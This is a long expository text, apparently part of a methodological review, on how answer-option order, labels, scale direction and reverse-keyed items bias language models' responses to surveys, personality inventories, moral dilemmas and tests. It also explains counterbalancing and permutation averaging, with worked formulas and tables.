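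Larger models also shift their answers when the scale is reversed. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large on 180 opinion questions with four-point scales. In one version, 1 meant "Very important" and 4 meant "Not at all important". In the other, the labels were reversed but the numbers stayed in order. The study also varied whether the models replied with the number or the words of an option.

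All five models changed their answers significantly. Khan and colleagues found that people's answers to the same questions differ between 15 countries with a standard deviation of 0.114, on a range from 0 to 1. The two format changes often shifted the models' answers by more than that. A study that places a model closer to one country than another could therefore reach a different result if it reversed the scale.

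Training a model to follow instructions appears to reduce the problem. Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?*, used 1,235 opinion questions, each with five rewordings of the answer scale, six orders of the options and four styles of label. They tested eight open-weight models (models whose parameters are public) from four families. Each came in a base version, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version.

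The base models favoured the first options, reacted to the labels and sometimes completely reversed their answer to the same question. Instruction tuning cut the variance of the responses by about half, which reduces the typical deviation by only about 30 per cent. This is still a larger improvement than Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found in 2023, when instruction training did little to weaken the preference for the letter A. Kandlinger and colleagues also found that instruction-tuned models answered shuffled options more consistently without labels than with them.

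*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) found that reversing the agreement scale had little effect. Three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 12 billion parameters rated statements on scales with 2, 4, 5, 9 or 10 points, where 1 meant either strong agreement or strong disagreement. The number of points affected the answers more than the direction did, and neither had a systematic effect on the models' gender bias scores.

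Two features of the experiment may have hidden an effect. In the bias score, answers that support a stereotype cancel answers that contradict it, so individual answers can shift without changing the total. The example prompts that Merzlyakova and colleagues print name only the two ends of the scale, in a single sentence, instead of listing every option on its own line, so a preference for certain positions in a list may matter less.

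### Graded moral ratings

Huang combined a reversed scale with something close to a reversed statement. The models answered yes or no to each dilemma and also rated how acceptable each of its two courses of action was. The rating question had 24 versions, combining two scales (0 to 10 and 0 to 100), two directions (0 meaning totally unacceptable or totally acceptable), three wordings ("acceptable", "right" and "should") and the two courses of action. Converting both ratings to a range from 0 to 1 and subtracting one from the other gives a stance between −1 and +1.

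On an axis 2 units long, a model's stance on a dilemma had a typical spread of 0.10 to 0.21 across equivalent forms, depending on the model and its reasoning setting, with a median of 0.139. Stances on different dilemmas spanned at least 1.35 units in every configuration, so changing the form rarely turned strong support into strong opposition. Biases in the yes/no version of the dilemmas reached 0.9 on an axis of the same length.

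Wording accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation between forms, and scale direction for about 20 per cent. The choice between a 0–10 and a 0–100 scale accounted for only 2 to 3 per cent. Another 25 per cent came from combinations of wording and direction. The effect of reversing the scale therefore depends on how the question is worded, so a researcher cannot measure it once and subtract the same amount from every question.

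The spread probably understates the effect on a single rating. A model that favours high numbers rates both courses higher, and subtracting one rating from the other removes most of that bias. The bias remains in ratings of a single statement, which is one reason Phi-3-mini's shift of 0.20 is not directly comparable.

Huang also tried scales with negative numbers, from −10 to +10 and from −100 to +100, and these moved the models' stance by no more than 0.06 on average. By contrast, people's answers changed considerably in the German survey that Schwarz and Hippler describe when the scale was numbered from −5 to +5 instead of 0 to 10.

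A reversed scale can also show whether a surprising answer is genuine. In one dilemma set in Rwanda, Gemini 3 Flash had a stance of +0.99 in favour of sacrificing someone, while the average for the other models was −0.67. Huang read about 20 of its replies to this and two similar dilemmas. The model chose the "acceptable" end of the scale whether that end was high or low, so a tendency to pick high numbers cannot explain its answers.

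### A reversal that the model does not see

Some studies reverse only the scoring. Bosnjakovic (2026), in *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, tested models for "false balance", or treating two sides of a question as equal when the evidence favours one. Each item was a short passage with a blank and five possible ways to fill it, scored from 1 to 5. In the original version, 1 stood for weighing the evidence properly and 5 for insisting on balance. For the reversed version, Bosnjakovic swapped the meanings of 1 and 5 and had models write new items to fit.

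GPT-5 averaged 1.247 on the original version and 4.653 on the reversed one. Exactly reversing 1.247 would give 4.753, so the results are close, although the new items make an exact comparison impossible. This is good evidence that the measurement does not depend on which end of the scoring scale counts as good. The result does not show whether the printed direction of the scale matters, because Bosnjakovic shuffled the options in both versions and the model never saw the scores attached to them.

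### Reversing the statement in 56 models

Meyer and colleagues carried out the largest test with forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. They gave the IPIP-NEO-300, a 300-item personality inventory, to 46 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and ten proprietary models, including some from the Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini families. They presented each item in a new conversation and set the temperature to zero to remove random variation in the answers. They compared the models with 20,993 people who had completed the same inventory.

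The inventory measures five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Between 40 and 60 per cent of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed. Let F be a respondent's average answer to the forward-keyed items of a trait, and R the average answer to the reverse-keyed items before reverse-scoring. Under the equation that Meyer and colleagues use, and leaving out random noise,

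F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

where θ is the trait, b the bias and m the midpoint. Solving for the two unknowns gives

trait: θ = m + (F − R) / 2

bias: b = (F + R) / 2 − m

The trait comes from half the difference between the two averages, and the bias from half their sum. In the worked example, the two answers with the "agree" end first, 4.7 and 2.7, give a trait of 4 and a bias of 0.7.

The same equations predict how F and R correlate across many respondents. Differences in the trait move F and R in opposite directions, while differences in acquiescence move them in the same direction. If the trait and acquiescence are independent, the covariance of F and R is the variance of acquiescence minus the variance of the trait. A negative correlation therefore means that respondents vary more in the trait than in acquiescence, and a positive correlation means the reverse.

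| Correlation between F and R | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 models | +0.73 | +0.64 | +0.81 | +0.61 | +0.68 |
| 51 models that varied their answers | +0.63 | +0.57 | +0.74 | +0.55 | +0.59 |
| 20,993 people | −0.73 | −0.74 | −0.75 | −0.69 | −0.82 |

The correlation, ρ, is positive for models and negative for people on every trait. The share of variation that comes from bias is (1 + ρ) / 2. For neuroticism, this is 84 per cent among the models and 9 per cent among the people. Across all five traits, it ranges from 81 to 90 per cent for models and from 9 to 16 per cent for people.

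Five of the 56 models gave the same number for all 300 items. Leaving them out lowers the correlations but does not change their sign (middle row of the table). The correlations also hardly changed when Meyer and colleagues kept only the reverse-keyed items without negation. This suggests that confusion over negative wording is not the main cause, although many reverse-keyed items contain a "not" and models handle negation unreliably.

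Among the open-weight models, bias fell only slightly with size, and the trend was not statistically significant for any trait. The proprietary models were less biased. Their typical bias was as large as the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as large on openness and extraversion.

### What the bias does to a score

The figure of 81 to 90 per cent describes the models' raw answers. How much of the bias reaches the final score depends on the questionnaire. If p is the share of reverse-keyed items, the equation implies that the average after reverse-scoring is

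score = θ + (1 − 2p)b

The whole bias enters the score when no items are reverse-keyed, and it cancels when half of them are. On the IPIP-NEO-300, 27 of the 60 neuroticism items are reverse-keyed, so only a tenth of the bias remains. By this calculation, bias accounts for about 5 per cent of the differences between models in the final neuroticism score, but would account for 84 per cent if the test used only the forward-keyed items. However, once a balanced questionnaire has cancelled the bias, the models' scores are close together near the midpoint, leaving little difference to compare.

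Many questionnaires are not balanced. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, asked models to answer a 68-item workplace survey as real Lithuanian employees might. Only 13 items are reverse-keyed, and two of the four scales have none. On a scale of attitudes to change, 5 of 18 items are reverse-keyed, which would leave 44 per cent of any bias in the score. In an earlier analysis, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had not reversed the models' answers to the 13 items, and correcting this mistake changed the models' ranking.

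Unbalanced questionnaires can also make a biased model look consistent. Researchers usually judge a questionnaire's reliability by whether its item scores rise and fall together across respondents. After scoring, the bias pushes items with the same keying in the same direction and items with opposite keying in opposite directions. If all the items are forward-keyed, differences in bias between respondents are enough to make the scores rise and fall together.

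Meyer and colleagues tested this with the five personality scales and 24 measures of attitudes to risk. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation between items was 0.61 for the models. Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of reliability with a maximum of 1, was between 0.85 and 0.96, which researchers would normally consider good to excellent. On balanced instruments, the average correlation fell to about zero and alpha was negative. Across all 29 instruments, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated with the apparent consistency of the answers at −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people.

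Meyer and colleagues list several limits of their study. They treated each model as one respondent in its default state, with no persona and a temperature of zero. They tested no base models and covered only personality and risk. Their equation leaves out other response habits, such as a preference for extreme or midpoint answers. Fifty-six models is a small sample for a study of individual differences, and they treat the results for the ten proprietary models as descriptive only. Some items, such as "I like to go to parties", may make little sense for a language model. They therefore warn against concluding that models have no stable dispositions.

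### Acquiescence or a pull to one end of the scale?

The bias b in Meyer and colleagues' equation combines acquiescence with any pull towards a particular line or number, because all of these change F and R in the same way. Some models leaned towards the upper end of the scale and others towards the lower end, which rules out a tendency to agree that all models share, though some models may still tend to agree and others to disagree.

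Some of the risk measures have no statement to agree with. In a choice between two lotteries, for example, the risky option is B in forward-keyed problems and A in reverse-keyed ones, so a constant bias must be a tendency to choose a particular letter or position. Bias was larger on the risk measures as a group than on the personality scales, but the risk measures also include ordinary rating scales, so the comparison does not show what kind of bias affects the personality answers.

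Meyer and colleagues also reversed the printed scale on all items at once for the open-weight models. This did not restore reliability, and consistency still depended on the share of reverse-keyed items. Their equation predicts this result whatever the source of the bias, b. If the bias is acquiescence, reversing the scale leaves it unchanged. If it is a pull towards the first line of the scale, b becomes −b, but the bias is still the same for every item and still differs as much between models.

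Comparing each model's bias in the two scale directions would be more informative. A bias that stays the same when the scale is reversed comes from the words, while one that changes sign comes from the position or the number. In the worked example, the bias is 0.7 in one direction and −0.1 in the other. Half their sum is the acquiescence, 0.3, and half their difference is the pull of the position or number, 0.4.

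Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the printed scale for only half the items, which would take less work than writing reversed statements. Nobody had tested this when they published. By the logic of the worked example, it would remove only part of the bias, because the pull towards the first line would cancel but the acquiescence would stay. On a questionnaire of forward-keyed items, half the answers would average 4.7 and half 3.9, giving a score of 4.3 instead of the true 4. Most of the bias could remain if a model strongly prefers a particular word, such as the preference for "no" that Huang measured in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

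The method would also depend on which items the researcher reversed, since Huang's ratings suggest that the effect of direction varies with the wording. Asking every item in both directions avoids that problem. Williams and colleagues split the replies to each question between the two directions, and *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* describes the same approach for value and personality questionnaires, with answers averaged over both versions. Neither procedure removes acquiescence, so reverse-keyed statements are still needed for that.

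## Why do order and labels affect the answer?

A model that leans towards B, or towards the last option in a list, could do so for several reasons. It may favour a letter regardless of the question. It may select an option but attach the wrong letter to it. It may give some positions in the prompt more weight than others. Or its stance may be so weak that any small bias decides the answer. More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and different ones seem to matter in different models.

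### A stored preference for a letter

A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, then gives a score, called a *logit*, to every *token* (word or piece of a word) that could come next. A higher logit makes a token more probable. In each layer, *attention* brings information from earlier places in the prompt to the current one. A *feed-forward network* then transforms the information at each place separately, partly by adding fixed vectors learned in training. If a model tends to choose the letter A whatever the question, one of those vectors may be raising the logit of A.

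Li and Gao (2024), in *Anchored Answers*, looked for such vectors in the four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They used only questions whose correct answer was not A. GPT-2 Large chose A on at least 97 per cent of the questions in each of five datasets, and the preference persisted when they replaced the text with random words or characters. Li and Gao traced much of this preference to a few feed-forward vectors in the later layers. When they translated one of these vectors into tokens, the first token was "A", and the others included "An" and "Aires".

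They then edited the vectors, subtracting the direction that makes A more likely and adding the direction for other letters. The edit raised GPT-2 Large's accuracy to at least 96 per cent on questions it had previously answered with A. This is good evidence that the vectors cause the preference, but weak evidence that the edited model can find the right answer, because no question had A as its answer. In the two-option dataset the answer was always B, so a model that stopped choosing A would get every question there right.

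*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found that, on legal questions, the bias depended mainly on position and only secondarily on the label. Stored preferences for letters therefore can't fully explain the bias on those questions. If they did, the bias would follow the letter whenever the letters changed. The small models that switched from A to I in the 2023 census experiment do fit that prediction.

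That study also gave models the options without the question. If a model ignores what the options say and picks line j with probability q_j, its accuracy when the correct answer is on line j is also q_j. Its accuracies for the four lines must therefore add up to 1. For Amazon's Nova Pro they added up to 1.085, an average of 0.271, which the study could not distinguish from the 0.25 expected by chance. So without the question, Nova Pro's choices reflected a preference for certain lines and little or nothing of what the options said.

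### From the chosen option to its letter

When options have letters, a model must choose an option and also produce its letter, a step called *symbol binding*. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) isolated this step with questions such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" All the models tested could reply with the colour itself, so any errors on the lettered version came from the format. Published training snapshots of the open model Olmo 7B show that it went from near chance to near perfect on the lettered version between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps. It still did poorly on harder multiple-choice tests at that stage, so binding appears to be a separate skill from knowing the answer.

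Wiegreffe and colleagues used *activation patching* to find which parts of a model determine the letter it answers with. They ran the same question twice, with the correct answer at A and then at B, and copied the internal state of one layer from the second run into the first. If the model's answer changes from A to B, that layer carries the information that determines the letter. In the instruction-tuned Olmo 7B, copying the state of layer 24 of 32 changed the answer, and a single *attention head*, one of 32 parallel attention units in that layer, was responsible.

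Unusual labels took more layers to process. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and a small Qwen model first raised the probabilities of A, B, C and D, and switched to the right letters only in later layers. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that Olmo's layer 24 encodes the position of the chosen option and layer 29 encodes its label.

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) reports a similar sequence in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. The study used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read the model's choice from its internal state. Just after the last option, a probe could identify the line with the winning option. With the letters shuffled, a probe for the winning letter failed at that point and succeeded only shortly before the answer. Patching the early state had almost no effect on the answer, but patching the last token before the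 letter had a large effect. The early signal is therefore readable but does not directly control which letter the model produces.

This sequence suggests that position and label effects could arise separately. The model could favour a position while it compares the options, and favour a letter when it converts its choice into a label. Neither study tests this. Wiegreffe and colleagues patched only questions that the model answered correctly in both versions, and Wong and colleagues did not measure position bias. Failed binding also can't explain a consistent preference for one letter by itself, because it produces wrong letters but something else must make one wrong letter more common than another.

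### Attention to some places in the prompt

The evidence that attention causes position effects is weaker. Li and Gao found attention heads in GPT-2 that gave more weight to A than to the correct option, and they swapped the two weights. In GPT-2 Medium, the swap corrected more than 90 per cent of the answers in one two-option dataset, but less than 30 per cent in each of the other four. The swap had little effect in GPT-2 XL. In these models, the stored vectors mattered more than the attention weights.

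A model reads the prompt in order, so it processes the first option before it has any others to compare it with. Wong and colleagues found that the internal states at the first label were distinct from those at the other labels in both of their models. In Llama 3.2 3B, the states mainly followed the order of the lines. In Qwen3 8B, rearranging the letters changed the pattern substantially, which suggests that this model represents position and alphabetical order together. Position and label may therefore be easier to separate in some models than in others.

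Fitch tested a simpler explanation for the primacy effect in Gemma 4, that the model copies the first match for a repeated phrase. If both documents contain "is" followed by the recommended word, the model might repeat the word it read first. Removing the repeated phrase should then weaken primacy. With neutral headings, removing it strengthened primacy, and the odds of choosing a word when its text came first rose from about 2.6 to 5.9 times the odds when it came second. With headings that marked one text as more authoritative, removing the phrase had no detectable effect. The experiment rules out this copying explanation, but it doesn't identify the real cause because Fitch did not examine the model's internal states.

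### A stance too weak to outweigh the pull

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between two investments, A and B, based on their expected return and risk. When some questions offered the same investment under both labels, nine of the models chose one label more than 95 per cent of the time on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose one label almost every time, while Llama 3.1 8B was the most balanced, splitting its choices about 58 to 42.

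When one investment had both a higher return and a lower risk, all 12 models favoured it. Buchanan and Foster averaged this result over both orders, so some individual answers may have been wrong. Still, it shows that a model can have an extreme preference between identical options and also respond to a clear difference in content. Replacing A and B with randomly chosen labels made no meaningful difference, so the preference was probably more for a position than for a letter.

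Huang describes the contest between stance and form with two parameters:

p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s)

p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s)

As before, p₊ is the probability that the model endorses a course of action when the form favours that action, and p₋ is the probability that it does so when the form favours the alternative. The stance θ comes from the separate acceptability ratings and runs from −1 to +1. The pull of the form, m, is in the same units. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. The parameter s sets how gradually the answer changes with the stance. When s is small, the answer jumps from almost always "no" to almost always "yes" as the stance crosses zero.

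Suppose m = 0.2 and s = 0.2. The table shows how the same pull affects four different stances.

| Stance θ | Form favours the course (p₊) | Form favours the alternative (p₋) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

With no stance either way, changing the form moves the probability of endorsement by 46 percentage points, compared with 4 points for a stance of 0.8. In every row, the change shifts the log-odds of endorsement by the same amount, 2m/s, which is 2 here. A shift of that size changes the probability much more near 50 per cent than near 100.

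A low s makes the model decisive, so its answers move a lot on a few close questions. At s = 0.05, an undecided answer moves by 96 points, but an answer with a stance of 0.4 moves by only 2. A high s makes the model indecisive, so its answers move slightly on nearly all questions. At s = 0.8, an undecided answer moves by 12 points and an answer with a stance of 0.8 moves by 10.

A small average bias can therefore reflect a weak pull or a strong one hidden by firm stances. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning had a stance near zero on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, so a pull could easily have shown in its answers. The estimate of m was only −0.03, although the margin of error, from −0.12 to 0.09, allows for a moderate pull. Gemini 3 Flash also had a small average bias, but its stance was near zero on only three dilemmas, and the fit suggests a strong pull towards "no" that was hidden by its firm stances.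 For Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning, s was 0.03, too small for Huang to estimate m precisely.

The equations assume that a form pushes equally hard in both directions and that a model with a stance of zero has no other lean. They also describe only behaviour, so the pull m could come from a stored letter preference, a fault in binding, attention, or a combination of these.

### Why knowledge tests look more robust

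Option order often has no effect when a question has a known answer. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the American Law School Admission Test (LSAT), first with the five options in their original order and then with the options shuffled. Shuffling changed GPT-5's score from 98.8 to 98.7 per cent, Claude Opus 4's from 97.9 to 98.0, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 98.6 to 98.5.

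GPT-5 went from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, on only five questions after the options were shuffled, and no model chose the five letters in significantly uneven proportions. These results are more convincing evidence against a position effect than unchanged accuracy, which would not be enough to rule one out because a model that always chose the first option would score about 20 per cent both before and after shuffling.

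Two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, switched between right and wrong answers on 30 and 25 per cent of the questions respectively, about equally in each direction. Ku attributes this to randomness, which is plausible because the models gave the same answer in all five runs of the same prompt on only 35 and 45 per cent of questions.

In Huang's terms, a question that a model can solve is like the bottom row of the table, where the content outweighs any moderate pull. Opinion items have no correct answer to outweigh it. If a model leans only slightly towards blaming individuals or social conditions for crime, its answer belongs near the top of the table. The LSAT result shows that order rarely changes strong models' answers to questions they can solve, but m may not be zero, so order could still change the same models' answers on a political or personality questionnaire.

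Order effects reappear on questions with known answers when the questions are harder for the model. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved every correct MMLU answer to each letter in turn, as Zheng and colleagues had done, and measured the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy. With a prompt to think step by step, GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English but 20.8 in Chinese, and Qwen3 32B's was 2.9 points in English but 29.5 in Arabic. Weaker command of a language probably explains part of this difference, but it is unlikely to be the only cause, because GPT-5.2's gap in Arabic was only 6.0 points.

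*Tampered ML* (2026) had models compare a piece of machine learning research with a copy that contained a deliberate flaw. Models often picked the sound version in one order but not in the other. A preference for whichever text came first could explain this, so the study checked the reasons models gave when they were right in only one order. Claude Opus 4.6, which had one of the most visible position effects, correctly identified the flaw in 92 per cent of these cases. Order therefore seems to affect whether a model notices or acts on a flaw, not just which letter it gives as its answer.

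A model's uncertainty is a plausible common factor in these results. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) found that option bias was associated with both a model's accuracy and the uncertainty of its output, but cautioned that the association does not establish a cause.

### What reasoning before the answer changes

Reasoning often reduces the effect of option order on knowledge tests. When models answered MMLU questions directly, without examples, Li and colleagues measured gaps of 15.3 points for Qwen3 1.7B, 12.1 for Qwen3 235B and 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4. Adding "Let's think step by step" cut these to 5.1, 2.7 and 1.5. But GPT-5.2's gap stayed at 3.6, and with five solved examples in the prompt, step-by-step reasoning raised it from 2.2 to 8.1.

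On the moral dilemmas, the largest biases shrank when the models used reasoning. Huang measured the combined effect of word and position in the "yes or no" order, with and without reasoning. With reasoning, the effect moved towards zero by 0.70 in Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.31 in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 in Claude Opus 5.

Other models changed less, or changed in ways that the total did not show. At maximum reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6's position effect fell from −0.13 to −0.02, but its preference for a particular word did not clearly change. Huang collected the maximum-reasoning answers about two weeks after the others, and the model's behaviour drifted over that period, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference. In GPT-5.4 mini, the total was 0.01 without reasoning, 0.19 with low reasoning and 0.11 with high. In GPT-5.6 Luna, the total stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 at every level,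 while a separate preference for the affirmative verdict, whatever its label, fell from 0.42 to 0.22.

Turning on a reasoning setting does not guarantee that a model reasons. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning tokens in 96.5 per cent of calls, Claude Sonnet 5 in 99.1 per cent and Luna in 60.5 per cent. Even with a budget of 8,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.6 typically used seven reasoning tokens, compared with 656 at maximum effort. A comparison between "no reasoning" and "low reasoning" may therefore compare two sets of answers that were both produced without reasoning.

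When models reason, part of the improvement may come from firmer answers rather than a weaker effect of the form. In Haiku 4.5, reasoning reduced the estimated m by 59 per cent, but s fell by about as much, so the ratio m/s went from −1.11 to −1.21. That ratio determines how far changing the form moves an undecided answer. By Huang's equations, it would move by about 50 percentage points without reasoning and 54 with it. Reasoning narrowed the range of dilemmas on which Haiku was close to undecided, but within that range the form mattered as much as before.

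## How do counterbalancing and permutation averaging work?

Suppose a model chooses an option in 80 per cent of its replies when the prompt lists it first, and in 50 per cent when the prompt lists it second. The average, 65 per cent, estimates how often the model would choose that option if its position made no difference. The 30-percentage-point gap is the position effect.

*Counterbalancing* means asking each question in forms that make a bias push equally in both directions. For longer lists of options, the usual method is *permutation averaging*, in which the researcher asks the question with its options in several orders and averages the answers for each option.

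### Why the bias cancels

Let f₊ be the result on the form that favours an option, and f₋ the result on its mirror image. The results can be percentages, probabilities or scores in points. Any two such numbers split into a part that both forms share and a part that changes sign between them:

symmetric part: S = (f₊ + f₋) / 2

antisymmetric part: D = (f₊ − f₋) / 2

In the example, S is 65 and D is 15, so listing the option first adds 15 points and listing it second subtracts 15. Huang's stance (z) and bias (b) are the same two quantities on a scale from −1 to +1. With S and D written as probabilities, z = 2S − 1 and b = 2D, so both are 0.3 here.

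The split is only arithmetic. S equals the true value t if the bias is additive, meaning that it adds some amount d on one form and subtracts the same amount on the other:

S = ((t + d) + (t − d)) / 2 = t

D = ((t + d) − (t − d)) / 2 = d

The two results being averaged must measure the same content, such as endorsement of the action in Huang's "approve" and "oppose" questions. Averaging the "yes" replies to both questions would cancel the stance and leave the pull towards "yes".

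The proof for n options is similar. Let tᵢ be the probability of option i without any bias, and let δ₁ to δₙ be the amounts that each line of the list adds or takes away. Option i then has probability tᵢ + δ₁ on the first line, tᵢ + δ₂ on the second, and so on. The probabilities on any form add up to 1, and so do the tᵢ, so the δs must add up to 0. If option i appears on every line equally often, its average is

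tᵢ + (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ) / n = tᵢ

*BayesBench* (2026), which tests how models revise their beliefs as evidence arrives, relies on this result. It also averages by line instead of by option, which gives line 1 an average of 1/n + δ₁. The same calls can therefore be used both to remove the bias and to measure it.

If the letters always run A, B, C down the page, each δ combines the effect of a line's position with the effect of its letter. Averaging cancels both, so the researcher doesn't need to know which was stronger.

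### One item through its rotations

The table uses a question about who should pay for university as its example. Without bias, the model would choose "the government" in 50 of 100 replies, "students" in 30 and "employers" in 20. Listing an option first, with the letter A, adds 20 replies to its count, while listing it second subtracts 5 and listing it third subtracts 15.

| Letter | Form 1 | Form 2 | Form 3 | Average by letter |
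|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | government, 70 | students, 50 | employers, 40 | 53.3 |
| B | students, 25 | employers, 15 | government, 45 | 28.3 |
| C | employers, 5 | government, 35 | students, 15 | 18.3 |

A study that used only form 1 would find strong support for government funding, while one that used only form 2 would find that the model favours making students pay. Averaging along the rows gives the model's preference for each letter and nothing about funding. The researcher has to translate each letter back into its option first:

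government: (70 + 35 + 45) / 3 = 50

students: (25 + 50 + 15) / 3 = 30

employers: (5 + 15 + 40) / 3 = 20

### Counting choices and averaging probabilities

The method needs either probabilities or several replies to each form. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, give an example from a small Qwen3 model whose parameters they had stored at reduced precision. Asked which items would be most useful during a power failure, the model answered A under all four rotations. Counting one choice per form gives each option one vote, which doesn't show which content the model favours. Averaging the probabilities puts flashlights and batteries first at 0.38, with the runner-up at 0.24. Across 1,200 knowledge questions, averaging the probabilities over four rotations raised this model's accuracy from 35.1 to 47.8 per cent, and that of the full-precision version from 49.4 to 54.8.

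A plain average of the probabilities is exact when the bias is additive. If the bias multiplies the odds, as in the equations that Huang fits, the researcher should average the logarithms of the odds. In the opening example, the odds are 4 to 1 when the option is first and 1 to 1 when it is second. Averaging their logarithms gives odds of 2 to 1, or 66.7 per cent, while the plain average gives 65 per cent. The two methods differ more when the probabilities are close to 0 or 100 per cent.

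### The number of calls each design needs

A call is one prompt sent to the model. The table gives the calls for one complete set of forms, before any repeats.

| Design | 2 options | 4 options | 5 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two directions | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| All orders | 2 | 24 | 120 |
| Rotations | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Rotations of the list and of its reverse | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Random orders | any number | any number | any number |
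| Rotated order crossed with rotated labels | 4 | 16 | 25 |
| All orders crossed with all label assignments | 4 | 576 | 14,400 |

Crossing keying with scale direction, which also removes acquiescence, takes four calls for each pair of opposite statements.

### Two directions for a rating scale

An agreement scale has a natural order, and a shuffled version such as "Agree, Strongly disagree, Neither" would make the question odd. Researchers therefore usually print the scale only forward or reversed.

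Presenting a scale in both its original and reversed order balances the two ends but does not put every option on every line. On a five-point scale, "Neither" is on the third line both times, and "Agree" is on the second or the fourth. If a model tends to choose the third line, that tendency inflates the share of "Neither" in both orders, and averaging the results does not remove the inflation.

Averaging over both scale directions removes an additive position bias from the average score. On a 5-point scale, the line that holds the option worth 5 points in one direction holds the option worth 1 in the other, and the same goes for 4 and 2, so the options on each line are worth 3 points on average. The bias makes a model choose some lines more often and others less often. Because these changes add up to 0, they don't affect the average score. Two directions are therefore enough for reporting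 average scores, but not for reporting how often a model chose each option.

Some studies use one scale direction for their main results and the reverse as a check. *Stance Drift* (2026), a study of how AI tools distort the messages people write with them, listed its agreement options from positive to negative, as most human surveys do. A summary measure was 0.570 in that order and 0.584 in reverse, so the overall result hardly depended on direction, although shifts on individual items could have offset one another.

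*QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) describes software that automatically reverses or shuffles answer options and changes their labels. In its example of a reversal, the number 1 first stands for "Very important" and 5 for "Not important", and the two meanings then trade places. The numbers stay in place while the words move, so averaging answers across the two forms removes bias towards both the number 1 and the option listed first.

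### All orders, or only the rotations

Options with no natural order, such as the three sources of university funding, can appear in any order. Using all n! orders of n options puts each option on each line equally often, and puts it before, after and next to each of the others equally often. Each letter stays on the same line, so the design removes the combined effect of letter and position but doesn't show how much each contributes.

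Covering every order takes many more queries as the list of answers grows. A list of six answers has 720 orders, and a list of seven has 5,040. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used at most 5,000 orders for lists of more than six answers, and at most 50 for OpenAI's models, which they had to pay to query.

Using only rotations takes far fewer prompts than using every possible order. The four rotations ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC put each option on each line once, which is all the cancellation proof requires. But they don't balance which option comes directly before which. B comes directly after A in three of the four rotations and never directly before it. If a model judges B differently after reading A, the average still includes part of that effect.

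Khan, L and Misri compared the average over four rotations of the option list with the average over four rotations of the reversed list. In the full-precision model with 0.6 billion parameters, the chosen option differed between the two averages 19 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent between two single orders. In the model with 1.7 billion parameters, the figures were 15 and 28 per cent.

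Other sets of four orders also balance which option follows which. In ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB, each option appears in each position once and directly follows each of the others once. It's unclear how much this helps in practice. Zheng and colleagues tried several sets that put each option under each letter once, and all reduced letter bias by similar amounts.

### Random orders and complete crossing

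A researcher can also draw a new random order for each call. This balances the order only on average, since 20 random draws might put an option first 13 times. In *complete crossing*, the researcher uses every form in the design the same number of times.

The difference in precision depends on how strong the position effect is. Let p̄ be the average probability of choosing an option, V the variance of that probability between positions, and N the number of replies. The squared standard errors are

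random orders: p̄(1 − p̄) / N

complete crossing: (p̄(1 − p̄) − V) / N

When option orders are drawn at random, the estimate varies with the orders drawn as well as with the model's replies. Complete crossing uses each order equally often, which removes the variation from the draw. The table gives the number of replies needed for a standard error of 5 percentage points with two options, rounded up to an even number for complete crossing.

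| Chosen when first | Chosen when second | Random orders | Complete crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 65% | 91 | 92 |
| 80% | 50% | 91 | 82 |
| 95% | 35% | 91 | 56 |
| 100% | 0% | 100 | 2 |

Reducing the standard error from 5 points to 1 takes 25 times as many replies. In the second row, that means 2,275 replies with random orders and 2,050 with complete crossing. Complete crossing saves only a tenth of the calls in that row, but it saves nearly all of them for a model that always picks the first line. It also has a large advantage when the researcher can read probabilities directly, because the replies then add no noise. In the second row, two calls then give exactly 65 per cent, while random orders need nine calls for a standard error of 5 points.

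Random orders work relatively well when only the average over many items matters. If 100 items each have the 30-point position effect and the model answers each once in a random order, the random choice of orders adds a standard error of only 1.5 points to the average.

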